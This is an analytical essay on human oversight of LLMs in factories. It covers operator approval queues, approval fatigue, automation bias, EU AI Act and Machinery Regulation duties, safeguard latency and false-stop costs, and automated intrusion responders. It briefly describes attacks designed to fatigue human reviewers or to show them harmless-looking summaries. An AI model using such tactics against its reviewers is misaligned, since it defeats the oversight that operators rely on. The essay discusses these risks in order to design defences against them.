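There is little direct evidence on how quickly control-room operators approve an LLM's commands. The experiments with OperAItor and the two heaters timed models and validators, not people, and the operators at the beverage plant had no LLM commands to approve. Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues report that most approaches to LLMs in manufacturing don't adequately address real-time validation or human oversight. A plant should therefore replace the 2-minute figure with times measured with its own operators, including on night shifts and during faults.

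*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports from software development of trouble with agents that work on users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

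These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often approval prevented damage. Plant operators also have training and responsibilities that a programmer at home doesn't. I still expect uninformative prompts to be a problem in factories. An operator learns less from "Change setpoint to 78 °C" than from "the tank will peak at 81 °C in nine minutes, 9 °C below its limit". A digital twin could supply that forecast, and the simulation could run while the request waits in the queue. The simulation took about 94 seconds in OperAItor, so it wouldn't lengthen a four-minute wait.

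Handling alarms leaves the operator less time for approvals. If alarms take up 10 minutes of every hour, the operator can review only about 25 requests an hour. When 20 requests arrive an hour, the mean time to a decision rises from about 6 minutes to 12, and when 27 arrive, the operator can't keep up. In the beverage plant's worst cleaning run, the status label changed about ten times a minute during the final rinse. If each change had set off an alarm that took 10 seconds to deal with, the operator would have had 100 seconds of work every minute. In CISA's fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures, one requirement is that false alarms be rare and that alarms come with enough context to act on, to prevent operator fatigue.

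Fatigue can lead people to approve whatever they are shown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity call this approval fatigue a core vulnerability. It also describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause this fatigue, or to present a harmless-looking summary to a reviewer inclined to trust the machine.

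That inclination, called automation bias, can affect even a well-rested operator. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand. It suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses. For an approval screen, this means showing sensor readings directly from the plant beside the LLM's explanation. An LLM that has misread a temperature will probably repeat the mistake in its explanation, so comparing its recommendation with its explanation would not reveal the error.

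### Whether a hurried approval is oversight

If the operator with 27 requests an hour spends 1 minute on each instead of 2, the mean time to a decision drops from 20 minutes to under 2. It would drop further if the operator stopped reading the requests, and a manager who looked only at the queue would see both changes as improvements.

Hurried approval does harm only when it lets harmful commands through. Suppose 1 request in 100 is harmful, or about two per eight-hour shift. An operator who catches 90% of them misses about one every five shifts. If hurrying lowers the share caught to 50%, the operator misses about one per shift. These percentages are invented, but a plant can measure its own.

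*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests several ways to detect when reviewers have stopped checking requests carefully. One warning sign is that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Another is that complicated requests take no longer to review than simple ones. A more direct test is to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer catches. In a factory, the software would have to block the planted commands even if the operator approved them.

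Such tests need a fair number of errors. An operator who catches only 86% of bad commands on average has about a 1 in 20 chance of catching all 20 in a test. The planted requests also join the queue, and one more per hour raises the mean time from 20 minutes to 30 in the busiest case above. It is better to run the test at a moderate load and then keep the real load at that level.

In my view, a hurried approval counts as oversight only if the operator could realistically have rejected a bad command. The operator needs enough information to recognize the problem, enough time to read it, and the authority to refuse without having to justify every lost minute of production. Without these, the approval records who was on duty but does not protect the plant. It may even make the plant less safe if engineers have left out a range check because a person approves every command.

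### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and monitor its operation
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
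- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It sets no response time and doesn't generally require approval before each action. It explicitly requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An LLM supervisor that works within approved limits, with a trained operator watching and a working stop button, could therefore comply.

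The European Union postponed these duties in Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For AI in certain regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

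Many factory LLMs will fall outside Article 14. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimization or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies AI that acts as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water system as high-risk, but not a tool that predicts maintenance needs for a gas pipeline, because the pipeline's safety systems work independently of it. Ordinary manufacturing isn't among the listed sectors.

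The July amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where Article 14 doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The rest of the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, industry representatives have asked to delay its requirements on protection against corruption and on logging changes to safety software until 11 December 2027. The company's *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which lists amendments up to 27 July 2026, includes no such delay.

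The European Union's text places these duties on the design of the machine:

- Faults, logic errors and reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
- The control system must prevent changes to settings that could create a hazard, whether the machine or an operator makes them.
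- Emergency stops must back up other safeguards and not replace them.

Under the third of these duties, the machine must block a dangerous setting even if an operator approves it, so it needs a hard limit as well as an approval screen. The regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to change its operating conditions without human intervention, as long as this creates no hazard.

It also tells designers to take account of ergonomic principles, including avoiding work rates set by the machine and avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. An operator who has to clear 27 LLM requests an hour arguably works at a rate set by the machine, and one who watches an LLM all day for a rare mistake has to concentrate for long periods.

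CISA's advice to keep a human in the loop is voluntary and separate from these laws. Both laws' oversight rules would probably allow an EU factory to let an LLM act without human approval if the LLM only saves energy and a failure wouldn't endanger anyone.

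## From delay and false stops to lost output

Approval queues, firewalls and AI judges all add delay. A plant earns its income from the good units it makes, and only some delays reduce the number of those units.

Latency is how long one item spends in a step, and throughput is how many items the step completes per hour. A tunnel oven may take 20 minutes to bake a loaf and still deliver 3,000 loaves an hour, because it holds 1,000 at once. Takt time is the available production time divided by the number of units that customers need. If a packaging line has to fill 864,000 units in a 24-hour day, its takt time is 100 ms. The bottleneck is the step with the lowest throughput, and it limits the output of the whole plant. Slowing any other step does not reduce output until that step becomes the new bottleneck.

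Factories often combine their losses into one number, overall equipment effectiveness (OEE):

OEE = availability × performance × quality

Availability is the share of planned time in which the line runs, performance is its actual speed as a share of its rated speed, and quality is the share of units that are good. A line that scores 95%, 95% and 99% has an overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) of about 89%, the product of the three. A safeguard can lower availability by stopping the line when nothing is wrong, performance by slowing it, and quality by rejecting good units.

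### A slow check on the packaging line

The packaging line runs at 600 units a minute and has 18 ms of slack. A check that takes 80 ms per unit can handle 60,000 ÷ 80 = 750 units a minute, which is more than the line needs. One that takes 120 ms can handle only 500, so it becomes the bottleneck. Two 120 ms checks working in parallel on alternate units can handle 1,000.

The parallel pair restores throughput, but each unit still waits 120 ms, which is 102 ms more than the slack. On a conveyor moving at 1 m/s, a unit travels 10.2 cm in 102 ms, so the engineer can absorb the delay by moving the reject arm that far downstream. The 80 ms check has enough throughput but exceeds the slack by 62 ms, so the arm would have to move 6.2 cm.

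If the arm can't move, the engineer has to slow the belt. The arm is 8 cm from the sensor, the distance a unit travels in 80 ms at the original belt speed. With a 120 ms check, the whole chain takes 62 + 120 = 182 ms, so the belt can move at 0.44 m/s at most. The table shows the resulting output in units per minute.

| Check | Arm stays in place | Arm moves downstream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One 80 ms check | 338 | 600 |
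| One 120 ms check | 264 | 500 |
| Two 120 ms checks in parallel | 264 | 600 |

An engineer who bought a second computer to run the checks in parallel would gain nothing without moving the arm. The loss of output also depends on the rest of the plant. If the filling machine upstream delivers only 480 units a minute, or one every 125 ms, a single 120 ms check does not reduce output once the arm has been moved.

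### The cost of a false stop

A fast check can reduce output more than a slow one if it stops the line by mistake. Suppose a check takes 1 ms, easily within the slack, but wrongly stops the line once per million decisions, and each stop lasts 10 minutes. At 864,000 decisions a day, the line loses an average of about 8.6 minutes a day, or 0.6% of its running time. Delay alone would cause the same loss if the check added about 0.6 ms to every 100 ms interval between units.

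Ten minutes may be too short for a false stop. Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024), a survey of large manufacturers, reports an average of 81 minutes to restart production after an unplanned stop. If each false stop lasted that long, the line would lose roughly 5% of its time. The survey's other averages, 27 hours lost per month over 25 incidents, imply about 65 minutes per stop. Both figures include stops caused by broken equipment, and a false stop should be shorter because there is nothing to repair.

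The output lost to a mistake depends mostly on how the check responds to a suspected problem. If it only pushes the suspect unit off the belt, one mistake per million loses less than one unit a day. If it stops the line for 10 minutes, each mistake loses 6,000 units. The line should therefore stop only for problems that rejecting a unit can't solve, such as a jammed arm or a person inside the guard.

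Engineers can also require two alarms in a row before the line stops. If the errors were independent, this would cut false stops from one per million decisions to one per trillion. But a dirty lens gives the same wrong reading every time, so the real improvement would be much smaller. Waiting for the second alarm would also delay every genuine stop by 100 ms.

Making fewer decisions also reduces the number of false rejections. An LLM supervisor that changes a setpoint once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, so a check with the same error rate would wrongly reject one about every two years. After a false rejection, the old setpoint would usually stay in force and the line would keep running.

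### How stopping time becomes distance

Delay in a safety function doesn't always slow the machine. Sometimes it moves the operator farther away. ISO 13855 is the international standard for how far a light curtain or similar safeguard must be from the danger it protects against. Until recently its basic formula was S = (K × T) + C. A third edition replaced it on 21 November 2024, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with one of the sensor maker's safety experts. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from another maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

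S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

- S is the separation distance, which must be at least 100 mm.
- K is the speed at which a person approaches: 2,000 mm/s for a hand or arm, and 1,600 mm/s for walking.
- T is the overall response time. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard itself, defines it as the time from the sensor's actuation until the intended reduction in risk, which usually means until the machine has stopped.
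- D_DS is how far part of the body can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. The trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation explains that this quantity was previously called C.
- Z is a supplement for the particular application, for example to allow for measurement errors or weakening brakes.

Suppose a machine takes 300 ms to stop, and D_DS and Z add up to 50 mm (illustrative figures). At 2,000 mm/s, the distance is 650 mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, the standard allows the lower speed of 1,600 mm/s, as long as the result is still at least 500 mm. The lower speed gives 530 mm. If a new check adds 100 ms to the stopping time, the distance grows by 160 mm to 690 mm. Where the higher speed applies, the same 100 ms adds 200 mm.

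The extra distance can reduce output even if the machine runs as fast as before. An operator who loads the machine by hand has to walk the extra 160 mm each way, which adds 0.2 seconds per cycle at walking speed. If a cycle normally takes 10 seconds, output falls by about 2%. A machine that moves towards people needs still more room, because the standard adds the distance the hazard travels before it stops.

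Only delays within the safety function count towards T. A command gate that checks setpoints doesn't change the distance, but a firewall between the light curtain and the drives does. A 1.2-second AI judge in that position would add 1.92 m to the distance and go against the government advice not to let LLMs make safety decisions.

Measuring T instead of calculating it can miss rare software delays. According to Pilz, engineers who measure T take the highest of 10 measurements. This may work well for a brake that takes nearly the same time on every stop, but if a software step is very slow once in 1,000 times, 10 measurements have only about a 1% chance of including a slow one. A proven upper limit for such a step is a much safer basis for the calculation.

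### Does protection lower output?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The check is on the critical path.
2. Its delay exceeds the slack.
3. The missed deadline reduces output.
4. No avoided loss makes up for the reduction.

If all four are true, the check lowers output overall. Each of them fails in many plants.

Engineers can often take a slow check off the critical path, for example by having the AI judge review the packaging line's reject threshold instead of each movement of the arm. This works less well when harm develops quickly.

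As for the second premise, slack depends partly on design. Moving the reject arm 10 cm creates 100 ms of slack. But a sealed machine may have no room to move the arm, and a motion controller with a 50-microsecond cycle has almost no slack.

A missed deadline doesn't necessarily reduce output. A late setpoint may only make the plant a little less efficient, and a delay at a step other than the bottleneck may have no effect. Lost output is much more likely when a safety message is late, because one late reply can halt the drives.

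The fourth premise is the hardest to judge, because nobody sees the losses that a check prevents. A boundary between the office and the plant can add to output by letting production continue during an attack on the office. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) describes "abundance of caution" shutdowns, in which a company stops its plant during an attack because it doesn't trust the equipment, even without evidence that the attack has reached it. Historically, these shutdowns made up about 30% of the physical disruptions the report tracked from cyberattacks. The report recommends stronger boundaries to avoid them. Ginter works for Waterfall, which sells boundary hardware, but the reasoning is sound.

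A check can also prevent a shutdown. Ruzbahani (2026), in *Gather or Act?*, simulated a chemical plant in which a group of sensor readings sometimes froze. The cause could be a failed network link, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or a frozen input module, which takes about an hour to replace. The wrong repair leaves the plant running on old readings while it drifts towards a shutdown. Tracing the link takes 2 minutes and would identify the cause.

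When the evidence left both causes possible, gathering more of it before acting was the best choice in 15.5% of decisions, and in 33.1% in a harder set of cases with no backup channel for the readings. Acting at once was therefore usually at least as good. When Ruzbahani scored every action with the true cause already known, gathering evidence was best in only about 1% of all decisions, because the right repair then always looks obvious. A manager who reviews an incident afterwards has the same hindsight and may well conclude that a useful check wasted time. The simulation covered faults and process disturbances, not attacks.

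All four premises can still hold. Suppose the packaging line is the plant's bottleneck, its reject arm is in a sealed enclosure, and company policy requires an AI check of every arm command. The check takes 120 ms, which forces the line to slow from 600 units a minute to 264. It prevents nothing, because it only repeats limits that the PLC already enforces.

The argument also leaves out some ways of losing output. A monitor that runs beside the critical path adds no delay, so the first premise is false, but it can still cause false stops. A slow monitor may also force the plant to run further from a limit, which can reduce its yield. A safeguard can therefore reduce output even when one of the argument's premises is false.

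### A break-even rule

A safeguard pays for itself if:

harmful events per year × share prevented × loss per event > yearly cost of the safeguard

The cost on the right includes lost output, false stops, and the price of buying and running the safeguard. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest rate of harmful events at which the safeguard is worth having:

break-even rate = yearly cost ÷ (share prevented × loss per event)

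This applies to production and property. Where people could be injured, the law and safety standards set minimum requirements that an owner can't relax to increase output.

An hour of downtime costs $36,000 in consumer goods and $2.3 million at a large car plant, according to Siemens. In ABB's *Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour*, a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 83% put the cost at $10,000 an hour or more. The most common range, chosen by 47%, was $10,000 to $99,999, according to the trade magazine Food Engineering.

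Both companies sell products meant to reduce downtime, and the Siemens figures come from only 181 interviews, with data up to March 2023. They also count lost revenue, which overstates the loss if the plant saves the ingredients for units it never makes or catches up later with overtime. They are still a reasonable starting point for an owner without their own figures.

At the consumer-goods rate of $36,000 an hour, each minute of downtime on the packaging line costs $600, or $1 per unit. The false stops from one mistake per million decisions cost about $5,200 a day, or $1.9 million a year. An attack in 2025 halted Jaguar Land Rover's factories for five weeks, according to BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*. If the check is meant to prevent an attack that would stop production for that long, the attack would cost about $30 million at the same hourly rate.

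The share of attacks that a check prevents is harder to find. The industrial cybersecurity company Dragos (2025) published an insurance-based model that associates well-designed network architecture with up to 17% less risk on average, and network monitoring with up to 16%. The model doesn't cover command checks, and companies with good networks may also be careful in other ways. The table uses 17% as a cautious assumption and 50% as an optimistic one.

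| False stops | Yearly cost | Break-even if 50% prevented | Break-even if 17% prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per million decisions | $1.9 million | One attack every 8 years | One attack every 2.7 years |
| 1 per 10 million decisions | $190,000 | One attack every 80 years | One attack every 27 years |

Cutting false stops tenfold makes the check worthwhile even if attacks are a tenth as frequent. The false-stop rate is probably the easiest term for an owner to improve, because a record-only trial can measure it.

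The same rule applies to ordinary mistakes by an LLM. If each mistake would stop the line for an hour, a check that catches 90% of them and costs $1.9 million a year breaks even at about 58 mistakes a year.

### How uncertain the rates are

Ginter and colleagues counted 57 publicly known cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. They say this is certainly an undercount. Dragos (2026) counted 3,300 industrial organizations affected by ransomware in 2025. The two counts differ partly because Ginter and colleagues include only public attacks with confirmed physical effects.

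To turn a count into a rate, an owner also needs to know how many plants were at risk. If there were 100,000 comparable organizations (an invented number), the smaller count would mean one attack per organization every 1,750 years, and the larger would mean one every 30 years. A check that breaks even at one attack every 80 years would be worth adding on the second estimate but not on the first. A check that breaks even at one attack every 2.7 years would not be worth adding on either, so the owner could reject it without knowing which estimate is right.

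Trends are no more reliable. Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, points out that the report's "doubling" of attacks by governments and activists was a rise from 7 to 14. Attacks by governments alone fell from 6 to 3. Percentage changes mean very little with numbers this small. One count covers many kinds of cyberattack and the other covers only ransomware, so neither gives a rate for attacks through an LLM.

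The losses are as uncertain as the rates, because a few very large events dominate them. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost the economy £1.9 billion, within a modelled range of £1.6 to £2.1 billion, according to Computer Weekly. Ginter and colleagues put the company's own loss at roughly $1 billion. Under the break-even rule, an owner who counts only the company's loss will buy less protection than one who also counts the suppliers' losses. In the insurance model, worldwide business interruption losses are $12.7 billion in a typical year, according to Help Net Security's *Global OT cyber risk could top $329 billion, new report warns*. Dragos gives $172.4 billion for a year so bad that it should occur only once in 250 years. A company therefore can't learn much about its average loss from ten quiet years.

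An owner can measure an LLM's error rate directly, but rare errors take a long time to find. If a trial of 10,000 setpoint commands contains no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At one command a minute, that is up to 158 harmful commands a year, well above the 58 at which the check in the earlier example breaks even. That trial would take a week, and a trial long enough to rule out more than 58 a year would take about three weeks. A change of model or product could make the result outdated.

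### Choosing measures under a latency limit

When several safeguards use the same slack, the engineer can choose the combination that fits within that slack and avoids the greatest loss. The table gives invented figures for the packaging line and its 18 ms of slack.

| Measure | Added delay | Loss avoided per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range check | 0.2 ms | $400,000 |
| Two firewall crossings | 4 ms | $300,000 |
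| Second classifier | 15 ms | $500,000 |
| AI judge | 1,200 ms | $900,000 |

The judge doesn't fit within the limit, and neither do the other three measures together, which take 19.2 ms. The best choice that fits is the range check and the second classifier, which avoid $900,000. Moving the reject arm by 1.2 mm would make room for the firewall too and raise the total to $1.2 million, so it is worth finding out what a little more slack would cost before treating the limit as fixed. These totals assume that the benefits add up, but two measures may catch the same attack.

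*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of choice for gateways, the small computers that connect sensors and other devices to a network. In its system, ASPO, LLM agents propose measures from a list of ten, such as segmentation, blacklists and logging. Ordinary software then picks the highest-scoring combination that has no conflicts and stays within limits on delay, energy, memory and processing. An LLM that has read misleading data can still propose poor measures, but it can't add one that isn't on the list or exceed the limits.

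The limit on delay covers the measures but not the time ASPO takes to choose them. On ten Raspberry Pi computers connected to hosted LLMs, the median decision took about 22.5 seconds, and the slowest 1% took more than 28 seconds in one set of runs and more than 36 in another. That may be acceptable for a measure that stays in place for hours, but ten measures allow only 1,024 combinations, and ordinary software could score all of them in far less than a second.

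ASPO also rejected nearly all of its own plans (496 of 500 in one set of runs and 995 of 1,000 in the other) and fell back each time on a simple baseline, such as limiting the rate of traffic. The logged reasons account for at most 22 of the 496 rejections and 40 of the 995, although Jamshidi and colleagues present the rejections as strict enforcement of the limits. The larger set had only five approvals, yet they report that 63% of its plans with two measures were approved, with a margin of error that implies around 100 approvals.

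The experiment used recorded attack traffic on emulated gateways and tested whether each choice was permissible, but did not measure how much harm it prevented. It is therefore fair evidence that fixed rules can contain a bad proposal, but weak evidence that LLMs choose security measures well.

### A responder that may restart a live process

An automated responder can cause false stops directly. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026), of KTH university in Stockholm, used reinforcement learning, not an LLM, to train a responder that defends an emulated plant with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the responder reads six counts of network traffic and estimates how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, or reset one computer, one tank's process or the whole system. A reset restarts the target and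 changes its password and network address, which can briefly interrupt production.

The responder learned to keep a total penalty low. Each tank process that the intruder has corrupted adds 10 points per period, and each reset adds 3. Le and Stadler compared the responder with a simpler strategy, which resets a process when the expected penalty from corruption exceeds the penalty for a reset. This happens when the probability of corruption is above 3 ÷ 10 = 30%. If the strategy's probability estimates are accurate, about seven in ten resets just above that threshold interrupt a healthy process.

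Whether 30% is sensible depends on the plant. The break-even rule for a single decision is:

reset if probability of corruption > cost of a restart ÷ loss it would prevent

On the packaging line, a 10-minute restart costs $6,000. If tampering would otherwise ruin an hour's output, worth $36,000, the threshold is 17%. If staff would notice the tampering within 15 minutes, the loss is $9,000 and the threshold rises to 67%. The KTH model treats the loss from a restart as equal to the loss from nine seconds of corrupted operation, which would be far too low for this line.

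The best version of the responder performed almost as well as one that could see everything the intruder did. Le and Stadler tested it against three kinds of attacker, with 20 runs of 50 minutes for each. They report a single score for each run, which combines damage from the intruder with a penalty for resets, so the results don't show how often the responder interrupted a healthy process. It makes 2,880 decisions a day, so one needless 10-minute reset per 1,000 decisions would take up about 29 minutes, or 2% of the day.

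In *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, Pogorelec (2026) notes another weakness, which is that the responder estimates the intruder's progress using a model of the intruder's behavior that a real plant wouldn't have. An intruder who knew how the responder worked might even cause it to stop production by deliberately creating suspicious traffic, without ever reaching a PLC.

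The model leaves out operational safety, which Le and Stadler plan to add when they test the responder on an industrial testbed. Restarting the controller of a hot reactor could be much more dangerous than restarting a water tank's. Until those tests are done, a plant could let the responder reset supervisory computers on its own, since the PLCs should be able to run without them, and have it ask an operator before it resets a process.
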